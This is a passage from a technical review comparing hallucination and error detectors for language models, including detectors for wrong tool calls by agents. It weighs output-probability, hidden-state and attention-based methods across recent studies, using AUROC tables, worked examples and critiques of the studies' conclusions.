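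Most of these results come from forced decoding on existing datasets, so a low probability may only mean that the wording is unlike Llama's own. Shapiro and colleagues checked some simpler explanations and found that length alone predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the detector. A text classifier trained on the same responses has a macro-F1 of 0.619, so the probabilities seem to carry useful information beyond what that classifier could learn from the words.

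On answers that Llama wrote itself, Shapiro and colleagues' detector had mixed results against detectors that use internal features. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.90, slightly above the 0.87 of TOHA, which uses attention. But TOHA scored much higher on CoQA, a set of conversational questions (0.84 to 0.65), and somewhat higher on XSum summaries (0.65 to 0.59). HaloScope, which uses hidden states, scored 0.84 on SQuAD, 0.67 on CoQA and 0.55 on XSum. Shapiro and colleagues took the TOHA and HaloScope scores from another paper, so the detectors may not have judged the same answers. Their own detector was not trained on any of these three datasets.

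### When the answer is a single word

Output probabilities are easiest to interpret when a model has to choose between two words. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were valid conclusions made invalid by a single edit. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

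The model's output probabilities were much more informative than its answers. It always chose YES, because the margin of YES over NO was always positive. But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, and it separated valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy to 81.0%. A linear detector using a hidden state had an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in its training data.

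| Model | Margin | Hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The margin is a single number and needs no training, yet it came within 0.01 of the hidden state in the two larger models. An untrained score can apparently work well if it measures the right quantity at the right token. The hidden state had a larger advantage when the 0.6B model had to check where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid, scoring 0.704 against the margin's 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.581 for the hidden state and 0.538 for the margin.

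The labels in this study record whether the conclusion is valid, not whether the model's answer is wrong, but a hidden-state detector can still reveal errors by disagreeing with the model. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the detector reached the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). The detector's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it also contradicted about 30 right answers. Flagging every disagreement would therefore catch 52 errors and raise about 30 false alarms. Even a small difference in AUROC can be useful when the model is already very accurate.

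*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, 2026) tracks how a similar choice develops inside the network. Lee and Yoshinaga asked models whether statements were true or false, applied the logit lens to the hidden state after each layer, and recorded the logits of six words: True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect. They averaged each word's logits over variants in capitalisation and spacing. This gives six numbers per layer, or 192 for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, instead of the 4,096 in one hidden state.

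They trained the same small neural network on these numbers and on the hidden state from the best single layer. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects and tested each detector on a subject it had not been trained on. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

| Model | Model's own answers | Hidden state | Six words' logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.508 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.819 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
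| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.899 |

Detectors that use the logits score within 0.02 of those that use the hidden state on every model, and slightly higher on Llama-3.1-8B. That result uses only layers 0 to 20, so the detector's input was 126 numbers. Most of what a hidden state reveals about these statements therefore seems to lie in a few directions that the model also uses to choose its answer.

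These features are still internal, because a user who sees only the output probabilities can't see the earlier layers. The labels record whether a statement is true, so a detector can have high accuracy without being good at finding the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers are already 90.0% accurate, and the detector adds less than a percentage point. The gain is large for Llama-3.2-1B, but that model's own answers are close to chance, like those of Qwen3-0.6B in the logic task. Moving the threshold on Llama-3.2-1B's final True and False logits might achieve much of the same gain without the earlier layers.

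### Do middle layers hold signals that the output loses?

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that a model's middle layers contain signs of uncertainty that its last layers discard because those signs don't help predict the next token. Another 2026 method, also called DRIFT, takes one layer's hidden states for all the tokens of a question and feeds them into a small transformer that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A second version also uses the tokens of the answer.

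The table compares the detector with semantic entropy, an untrained method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Each cell gives the AUROCs of semantic entropy, the detector using the question alone, and the detector using the question and answer, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
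| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 / 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.76 / 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.83 |

The detector beats semantic entropy in all 12 cases when its input includes the answer, and in 11 when its input is only the question, although its question-only leads on Llama-2 are small. Bhatnagar and colleagues also report that it beats HaloScope in 10 cases, but HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, while their detector learns from answers labelled by GPT-4o. Two of HaloScope's scores for Gemma match its scores for Qwen to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

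They compared layers by training a separate detector on each one. On WebQuestions, the best results came from around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, and scores declined towards the end of each network. The decline fits their explanation, but the information could also remain in the last layers in a form that is harder for a small detector to learn, since those hidden states must also specify the next token.

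Neither explanation shows that output probabilities are a worse basis for a detector. The main comparison includes no detector trained on output probabilities, and LOS-Net's results suggest one could be competitive. Training LOS-Net on the same answers and labels would test this directly.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also expect the gap between middle layers and output to grow in larger models. But in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the advantage of hidden states shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. Those models had at most eight billion parameters and the questions had one-word answers, so the gap could behave differently for long answers.

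In longer answers, some of the predictive success of hidden states may also come from visible features of the text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of checking them, a detector using ten visible features, such as length and format, scored 0.947 for Qwen3-4B on new types of argument, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state detector. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the text alone.

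Question difficulty can be another shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict the correctness of its final answer, using models that run the same layers several times for each token. Across different questions, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty and easily computed signals such as token log-probabilities. But they could separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't do because it is the same for both.

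## Does the ranking change with model size or architecture?

Attention features may improve slightly relative to hidden states as models grow, but the evidence is weak, and two models of the same size often differ as much as a small one and a large one. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about size in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*. They tested attention and hidden-state detectors on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that the better type switches back and forth as models grow, but their results don't support so definite a rule.

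### Detecting wrong tool calls

A language model working as an agent can write a tool call such as transfer_funds(acc="1234", amt=500), which another program runs. A call with a valid format and a real function name can still run even if the amount is wrong.

Noël and colleagues took 750 to 1,000 requests per model from the Glaive function-calling dataset. They counted a call as wrong if it didn't match the reference call. All detectors for a given model used the same calls, labels and split, with 15% of the calls (roughly 110 to 150) held out for testing.

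They put requests with identical reference calls on the same side of the split, which they say keeps familiar prompt templates out of the test set. But requests to transfer different amounts have different reference calls, so the same function could still appear in both training and test data.

### How connected is the attention graph?

Like LapEigvals, their attention detectors treat attention weights as a graph with tokens as nodes. They average the weights over all heads in a layer and ignore direction, so the link between two tokens is half the average weight the later token puts on the earlier one. The Laplacian is again D − W, where W contains the link weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each token's total link weight.

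The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always 0. The second smallest, the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. A definition in Noël (2026), *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, an earlier paper on tool calls, is equivalent to this:

Fiedler value = the smallest possible total of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of tokens

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between tokens i and j, and each token i gets a number xᵢ. The numbers must add up to 0, and their squares must add up to 1. The total is small when the tokens form two groups with only weak links between them.

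Suppose there are four tokens. Token 2 puts 0.6 of its attention on token 1, and token 4 puts 0.6 on token 3. Tokens 3 and 4 also put 0.1 on each of tokens 1 and 2. Each token's remaining attention is on itself and cancels out. Halving the weights gives a link of 0.3 inside each pair and four links of 0.05 between the pairs. To find the Fiedler value, we give each token a number x, with the numbers summing to 0 and their squares to 1, and minimize the total of each link's weight times the squared difference in x across it. The total is smallest when x is 0.5 for tokens 1 and 2 and −0.5 for tokens 3 and 4. Links inside the pairs then add nothing, and each of the four links between them adds 0.05 × 1², so the Fiedler value is 0.2. It drops to 0.04 if the attention weights of 0.1 fall to 0.02, and to 0 if they fall to 0, which splits the graph in two. Noël and colleagues associate low values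 with wrong calls.

Both detectors use five numbers from each layer, including the Fiedler value and the sum and entropy of the eigenvalues. The layer-by-layer detector takes all of them as input, 160 for a 32-layer model, and classifies them with a series of 200 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trajectory detector summarises how each number changes from the first layer to the last, using 15 statistics such as the mean and slope, and applies logistic regression. It can miss which layer was unusual, because a dip in layer 5 gives the same mean as an equal dip in layer 20.

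The hidden-state detector extends one from Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. From each of eight evenly spaced layers, it takes the hidden state at the function name, the average hidden state over the arguments, and the hidden state at the closing bracket. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produces 98,304 numbers, which are the input to a small neural network. The three detectors therefore differ in their classifiers as well as their features.

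### Results on seven models

The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Hidden state | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 (0.873–0.963) | 0.918 (0.857–0.971) | 0.856 (0.784–0.919) |
| Gemma-4-2B | 0.967 (0.935–0.990) | 0.918 (0.858–0.969) | 0.894 (0.827–0.950) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 (0.908–0.980) | 0.957 (0.922–0.985) | 0.896 (0.833–0.944) |
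| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.948 (0.909–0.982) | 0.933 (0.885–0.974) | 0.905 (0.854–0.955) |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 (0.934–0.999) | 0.924 (0.865–0.972) | 0.432 (0.327–0.543) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 (0.778–0.911) | 0.870 (0.811–0.922) | 0.888 (0.831–0.935) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 (0.824–0.933) | 0.917 (0.873–0.959) | 0.907 (0.853–0.953) |

Hidden states lead in four of the seven models, but in every row their interval overlaps that of the better attention detector. Because the detectors scored the same calls, a paired test would be more sensitive and could still show a real difference, but Noël and colleagues don't report one.

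They recommend the layer-by-layer detector for models with up to 3B parameters or at least 14B, and the trajectory detector for 8B models. But among the four models in the smaller range, the layer-by-layer detector leads only on Llama-3.2-3B, by 0.010. The recommendations for 8B and 14B are each based on one model.

The switch at 8B is also between two summaries of the same attention graphs, so it is weak evidence about which component predicts better. The decision trees showed clear signs of overfitting, with an AUROC of 1.000 on the training data but 0.870 on the test data. Noël and colleagues explain this by a signal spread thinly over the network. Of the 32 layers, 24 were informative on their own, but the average layer scored only 0.59. They suggest that smaller models concentrate the signal in a few layers, but they give these figures only for the 8B model.

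In the table, hidden states lead in four of the five models below 4B, and attention leads in both larger models. With only two larger models, this pattern could be chance. It could also come from the detector, because its hidden-state input grows with the model's width, from about 49,000 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B to about 123,000 for Phi-4, while its training set never exceeds 700 calls.

### Output probabilities on the same calls

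Noël and colleagues report that two untrained scores, token log-probability and agreement among five sampled calls, range from 0.51 to 0.62. Their table covers only five of the seven models, and some of its values fall outside that range. Log-probability scored 0.510 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.579 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.615 on Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.672 on Gemma-4-2B and 0.655 on Phi-4. The Phi-4 score treats a high probability as a sign of error. Agreement was useless on four models but scored 0.820 on Gemma when high agreement was treated as a sign of error, because Gemma's wrong calls were more consistent than its right ones.

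The best single attention-graph feature scored 0.767 to 0.874. It needed no trained classifier, but picking the best layer and measure requires labelled calls. Noël and colleagues did not train a detector on output probabilities, and training made a large difference in the LOS-Net results.

Sampling may also work better than these results suggest. Healy and colleagues used the same dataset and treated disagreement among three sampled calls as a sign of error. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method caught 73% of wrong calls with no false alarms. Its accuracy was 0.935, compared with 0.73 for their hidden-state detector.

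### The Llama-only test

Models from different families differ in more than size, so Noël and colleagues ran a second experiment with three Llama models. Each model had about 437 calls, which leaves around 65 for testing. The attention detectors in this experiment used only eight layers.

| Model | Hidden state | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
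| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

Hidden states score highest at every size, although their lead over the layer-by-layer detector shrinks from 0.316 to 0.077. Noël and colleagues conclude that attention detectors improve steadily with size. However, the layer-by-layer detector scored 0.918, 0.957 and 0.870 on the same three models when it used all layers, so the steady improvement appears only when its layers are restricted.

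The restriction was also one-sided. The hidden-state detector already used eight layers in the main experiment, so only the attention detectors lost information.

Hidden states scored 0.916 on Llama-3.1-8B here and 0.848 in the main experiment. Noël and colleagues attribute this 0.068 difference to the smaller sample. The difference is larger than attention's earlier 0.040 lead over hidden states on that model, so hidden states could easily have scored higher than attention.

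### A second benchmark and a merged detector

The second benchmark was a set of 500 harder requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, many of which need several calls at once. Attention and hidden states nearly tied on Llama-3.2-3B (0.894 against 0.898), and hidden states led on Qwen2.5-3B (0.800 against 0.742). On Llama-3.1-8B, attention led (0.842 against 0.679). This is the paper's best evidence that attention detectors do relatively better on larger models, but the intervals for the 8B model overlap (0.719 to 0.942 for attention and 0.538 to 0.828 for hidden states).

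Noël and colleagues also merged the two kinds of detector:

merged score = α × attention score + (1 − α) × hidden-state score

The merging weight α was chosen from 41 values between 0 and 1 by performance on validation data. On the Glaive calls, the merged score beat the best single detector only on Llama-3.2-1B, by 0.004, and was up to 0.020 worse on other models. For the five smallest models, α was at most 0.10, so the merged detector was almost the same as the hidden-state detector. An exception to the paper's conclusion that merging never helps is Qwen2.5-3B on the second benchmark, where the merged detector scored 0.838, compared with 0.800 for hidden states alone.

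Noël and colleagues also trained classifiers on both sets of features together, but this gave no reliable gain. The test was weak because the classifiers had about 100,000 inputs and were trained only on the small validation set. The layer-by-layer detector caught 14% to 31% of wrong calls that the hidden-state detector missed, and the hidden-state detector caught at most 7% that the layer-by-layer detector missed. The researchers still describe the two detectors as finding mostly the same failures.

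### Does grouped-query attention explain the collapse?

The trajectory detector scored 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini, which Noël and colleagues attribute to grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, each head compares its own query vector for the current token with its own key vectors for that token and every earlier one. Tokens whose keys match the query better get more weight. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

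Attention heads that share keys can produce very different weights if their queries differ. Suppose two heads share the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the usual scaling, the softmax gives the first head weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the second head 0.12 and 0.88. Noël and colleagues, however, argue that heads with shared keys produce identical or highly correlated weights, which leaves the Laplacian "rank-deficient".

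Every graph Laplacian has an eigenvalue of 0 and is therefore rank-deficient, so rank deficiency isn't a sign of failure either. A disconnected graph is a problem for the Fiedler value, but sharing keys doesn't disconnect the graph.

The explanation also conflicts with the other results. According to the paper, all three Llama models use grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys, as Phi-4 Mini does, yet the trajectory detector scored 0.856 to 0.896 on them. On Phi-4 Mini, the layer-by-layer detector scored 0.924 using the same graphs, so the graphs contained a useful signal that the trajectory detector missed. A fault in that one run is at least as plausible as an effect of the architecture.

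### Other evidence on architecture

Model family affects how well some attention features predict correctness. When Noël and colleagues ran LapEigvals on their tool calls, it scored 0.899 on Llama-3.2-3B but 0.623 on Qwen2.5-3B. Among the three Llama models, its scores ranged only from 0.772 to 0.899.

In the original LapEigvals experiments, Binkowski and colleagues got higher scores on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-3.2-3B for all six question sets, by an average of 0.055. But Phi-3.5-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 0.019 below the 8B model.

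The same attention pattern can indicate a wrong answer in one model and a correct answer in another. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, found that in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens put more attention weight on themselves when the answer was wrong. Most heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B showed the reverse, though less clearly. A detector trained separately for each model can learn either direction, but a rule that assumes one direction would fail on some models.

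Such differences are harder to trace to a particular design choice. Noël's *Geometry of Reason* (2026) reports that a different attention-graph measure best separates valid from invalid mathematical reasoning in Mistral-7B, and attributes this to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Noël explains Mistral's results on tool calls similarly. But Mistral-7B's window is 4,096 tokens, and Noël puts typical tool calls at under 200. A text that short fits entirely within the window, so any effect would have to come from how the model was trained.

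Architecture may also affect how attention ranks against hidden states. On one of Miyazato and colleagues' two sets of image questions, hidden states were better predictors than attention outputs for Llama-3.2-11B but worse for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### A cleaner test of size

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, compared features in four sizes of Qwen3. The Qwen3 models judged whether a supplied text supported answers written by other models, so size here means the size of the model reading the answer. Two detectors applied logistic regression to 64 numbers each, one using the sink scores of every attention head and the other using hidden states from one middle layer. A third detector used nine statistics of the output probabilities. Each cell gives the AUROC for hidden states, attention and output probabilities, in that order.

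| Model | RAGTruth | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.864 / 0.866 / 0.764 | 0.792 / 0.801 / 0.654 | 0.775 / 0.780 / 0.684 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.855 / 0.873 / 0.765 | 0.824 / 0.821 / 0.646 | 0.786 / 0.774 / 0.661 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.869 / 0.872 / 0.793 | 0.846 / 0.871 / 0.661 | 0.807 / 0.801 / 0.696 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.862 / 0.880 / 0.765 | 0.846 / 0.877 / 0.680 | 0.804 / 0.803 / 0.703 |

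Attention beats hidden states in eight of the 12 cases. The dataset matters more than model size, since attention leads at every size on RAGTruth but only at the smallest size on TRIVIA+. Its average lead is 0.005 for the 0.6B model, 0.001 for 1.7B, 0.007 for 4B and 0.016 for 8B. The lead tends to be slightly larger in the larger models, mostly because of HaluBench. Output probabilities are well behind at every size, perhaps partly because they reflect how likely the model would be to write an answer it didn't produce.

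Combining features worked better here than on tool calls. A detector that used both attention and hidden states beat the better of the two used alone in nine of the 12 cases.

Model size made no consistent difference to detection in the older results of Snyder and colleagues or CH-Wang and colleagues. The clearest effect of size appeared in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where output probabilities predicted correctness nearly as well as hidden states on the larger models but were further behind on the smaller ones.

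*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* makes the stronger claim that larger models' errors are easier to detect. Its main example is a single attention-graph measure in Llama-3.1-8B that flagged 213 of 217 wrong tool calls. However, only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were wrong, compared with 21.7% of all calls, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000. With the best combination of measures for each model, the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the lowest AUROC, at 0.845, compared with 0.875 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.900 for Mistral-7B.

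### Larger models and reasoning models

Noël and colleagues suggest that the layer-by-layer attention detector might rank first in models above 70B, but they extrapolate from one 14B model. Jalilifard and colleagues tested attention features on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which they chose because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They call its results the weakest among their four models and suggest that explicit reasoning makes attention patterns less informative.

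Their scores only partly fit this. Across two sets of closed-book questions, each tested at two sampling temperatures, Qwen3-32B had the lowest AUROC in two of the four settings. In one of the other two, it scored 0.817, higher than both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4's correctness labels were also slightly less reliable for Qwen, matching human labels on 87% of a sample of its answers, compared with 92% for Llama.

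On Qwen3-32B, the attention detector beat EigenScore by 0.04 to 0.08. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary. It is untrained, so this result doesn't show that attention would beat a trained hidden-state detector.

Healy and colleagues trained detectors on the hidden states of three models. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, and 0.71 and 0.69 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. Hidden states therefore still help to detect errors in a 20B reasoning model, but they did not train an attention detector for comparison.

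## Do the components carry different information?

Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch the same wrong answers or different ones. Researchers therefore train a detector on attention, feed-forward and hidden-state features together to test whether they hold different information about errors. Beigi and colleagues found that combining features raised accuracy, but Snyder and colleagues found that it did not help on factual questions, and it brought no reliable gain on tool calls. Gains are most consistent when each feature is a short summary, such as an entropy. Combining head outputs with hidden states has added almost nothing.

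### What a combination test shows

Suppose a detector trained on attention features has an AUROC of 0.75 on new answers, one trained on feed-forward features has 0.78, and one trained on both has 0.82. The improvement over attention alone shows that the feed-forward features held something the detector could not get from attention, and the improvement over feed-forward features alone shows the reverse. A study that leaves out one of the single-feature detectors can support only one of these claims.

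Combining features can improve prediction even when they hold the same kind of evidence. Suppose two scores both measure the model's uncertainty and average one unit higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Each score has independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Either score alone has an AUROC of 0.76, but their average reaches 0.84 because the errors partly cancel.

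The outcome also depends on the detector. Beigi and colleagues' detector improved when they added hidden states, even though it already had the outputs that make up those states.

When combining brings no gain, the features may be redundant. But overfitting to the longer input can also hide a real benefit.

### How contributions can cancel

A hidden state is a sum, so different contributions can produce the same hidden state. In a toy model, each vector has two numbers, which are used directly as the scores for "Berlin" and "Munich". For simplicity, the hidden state entering the layer is (0, 0) and there is no rescaling.

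| Case | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocks favour different cities | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Neither block favours a city | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

The hidden state is the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the hidden state cannot tell them apart. The separate outputs differ in entropy. The softmax turns (2, 0) into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37, and (1, 1) into two equal probabilities, with an entropy of 0.69. If conflict between the blocks were a sign of error, a detector would need the separate outputs to detect it here.

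Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so two blocks can change them in different directions without cancelling each other out. The sum may therefore preserve most of what each block contributed, but only an experiment can show how much it loses.

### Entropies from three places in each layer

Yang and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from each of four datasets, half of them with wrong answers, and recorded the models' internal states by forced decoding. The features were the logit-lens entropies of the attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state at every layer, 84 to 126 numbers depending on the model. They trained detectors on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest, using five random seeds.

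The table gives the mean AUROC of a linear detector over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Two rows add the entropy of a partial sum to that of the hidden state.

| Entropies used at each layer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.814 |
| Hidden state, and the state between the two blocks | 0.833 |
| Hidden state, and the sum of the two outputs | 0.860 |
| Hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output | 0.878 |

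The detector with all three entropies scored highest in all 12 cases. The last two rows are relevant to cancellation because both include what the blocks added to the hidden state, but only one separates the two outputs. Separating them raises the score by 0.018, so summing the outputs loses some information, at least for a detector that receives only entropies.

The control with three copies of the hidden state's entropy changed the linear detector's score by at most 0.0001. The same repetition raised a small neural network's mean score from 0.817 to 0.829, while the three different entropies raised it to 0.869. Almost a quarter of the network's gain could therefore come from the longer input. Yang and colleagues also compressed the three entropies per layer back to the original length using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The network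 still averaged 0.853, so most of the gain remained at equal length.

In a separate experiment, they added the attention and feed-forward entropies to the hidden state's entropy one at a time. The neural network scored higher here, averaging 0.868 with the hidden state alone. Each cell below gives the rise in AUROC from adding attention, then the rise from adding feed-forward.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
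|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.033 / 0.029 | 0.026 / 0.018 | 0.052 / 0.039 | 0.050 / 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.047 / 0.026 | 0.013 / 0.012 | 0.026 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.035 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.030 / 0.025 | 0.015 / 0.011 | 0.018 / 0.025 | 0.014 / 0.025 |

Both additions help in all 12 cases. On average, attention adds 0.029, feed-forward adds 0.025, and the two together add 0.041. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two entropies probably carry some of the same information.

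Yang and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines which features add more, with attention ahead in Gemma-2 and feed-forward ahead in Llama-3. In Gemma-2, attention adds more on all four datasets. They suggest that the model's mixture of full and sliding-window attention may be the reason, but they tested only one model with that design. The claim about Llama-3 is weaker, since feed-forward adds more on only two of the four datasets and leads by an average of 0.002.

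Which component adds more also seems to depend on the dataset. Attention adds more in all three models on HaluEval and SQuAD2, which are both grounded tasks. On TriviaQA, the only closed-book task, feed-forward adds more in Qwen and Llama. This is what the stored-facts hypothesis predicts, although Gemma is an exception and some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds.

Yang and colleagues added the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention and feed-forward distributions at each layer, and the average AUROC rose by only 0.001. Measuring this disagreement should help if the two blocks often give high probability to different words when an answer is wrong. However, the three entropies may already reveal most conflicts, as they do in the toy example, where two low-entropy blocks produce a high-entropy sum. Conflict between blocks could also be a poor sign of error, in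 which case the gain from separating them has some other cause.

No detector was trained on the attention or feed-forward entropies alone, so although the results show that both add information to the hidden state's entropy, they don't show whether the hidden state's entropy adds any to them. The full hidden state may also already contain the information that these two add to its entropy.

### Attention compared with the hidden state's update

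A detector can also combine two features by measuring how well they agree. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the attention or feed-forward block contributes more to each layer's change to the hidden state. They decided against measuring the attention output's share of the change because the feed-forward output depends on the attention output and may just reinforce it.

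Their score compares two distributions over the earlier tokens. To get the attention distribution, they average the raw attention scores over all heads and apply a softmax. The other distribution describes the update, Δh = a + m, by how far it points towards each token's hidden state:

projection on token j = (Δh · hⱼ) / length of hⱼ

A softmax turns these projections into a distribution too. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions over the 20 tokens with the most attention. Suppose attention puts 0.7 on "Germany" and 0.3 on "capital". If the update's distribution is also 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 and 0.9, the score is about 0.30 with base-2 logarithms. Each layer's score is averaged over the answer's tokens, and a small neural network classifies the answer from these averages.

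Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention dominates the update and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block does, but the score could be high even if the feed-forward output were zero. This is because attention multiplies each token's hidden state by learned matrices before adding the result, so its output can point away from the tokens it draws on most. It is safer to treat the score as a measure of agreement between attention and the update.

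The study tested whether attention contributed anything by replacing its distribution in Gemma-2 with equal weights on all tokens. Restoring the real attention scores raised the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.844 on HaluEval, from 0.777 to 0.814 on SQuAD, from 0.783 to 0.841 on HotpotQA and from 0.772 to 0.800 on TriviaQA. Attention therefore adds information to the direction of the update. However, the result doesn't separate attention from feed-forward, because the update already includes the attention output and the study has no matching test with attention alone.

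A combination can also outperform one of its parts and still be a poor choice. When Yang and colleagues reran this detector on their own data, it averaged 0.788, compared with 0.868 for the entropy of the hidden state alone with the same type of network.

### Head outputs combined with hidden states

The EnsemHalDet detector of Miyazato and colleagues provides the most complete test of whether head outputs and hidden states complement each other, because it also tests each feature alone. For each answer to a question about an image, they averaged every head's output and every layer's hidden state over the generated tokens. They used PCA to compress the hidden states to the size of a head output, then trained a separate logistic regression on each head and each layer.

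They then ranked these small detectors on half of the validation answers and kept the best 30 heads and the best 10 layers. On the other half, they added detectors one by one while the score improved, up to 10. A final logistic regression combined the chosen detectors' predictions. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs.

| Questions | Model | Heads | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
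| CRAG-MM | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| CRAG-MM | Pixtral-12B | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro | Pixtral-12B | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

Using both features beats the better single feature in two of the six cases, by 0.003 and 0.001, and does worse in the other four, by 0.006 to 0.024. Miyazato and colleagues conclude that the two features hold complementary signals, but these scores give little support for that.

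The selection procedure may partly explain this result. Llama and Pixtral each have 1,280 heads but only 40 layers, so heads are much more likely than layers to rank highly by luck. The half of the CRAG-MM validation set used for ranking has fewer than 200 answers, of which only about 30 to 40 are correct. For Pixtral on MMMU-Pro, the scores for both features together match those for heads alone to three decimal places under all four methods of combining detectors that the study compares. The procedure probably chose only heads in that case, though a copying error is also possible.

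*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition entry with a similar result. The system answered "I don't know" whenever its detectors predicted an error. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero. On single questions, the average score was 0.010 with hidden states, 0.035 with attention heads and 0.036 with both. In conversations, the scores were 0.089, 0.097 and 0.094 respectively. The combined system averaged the predictions of 58 head detectors and only seven hidden-state detectors, so its results could hardly have differed much from those of heads alone.

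### Attention weights combined with hidden states

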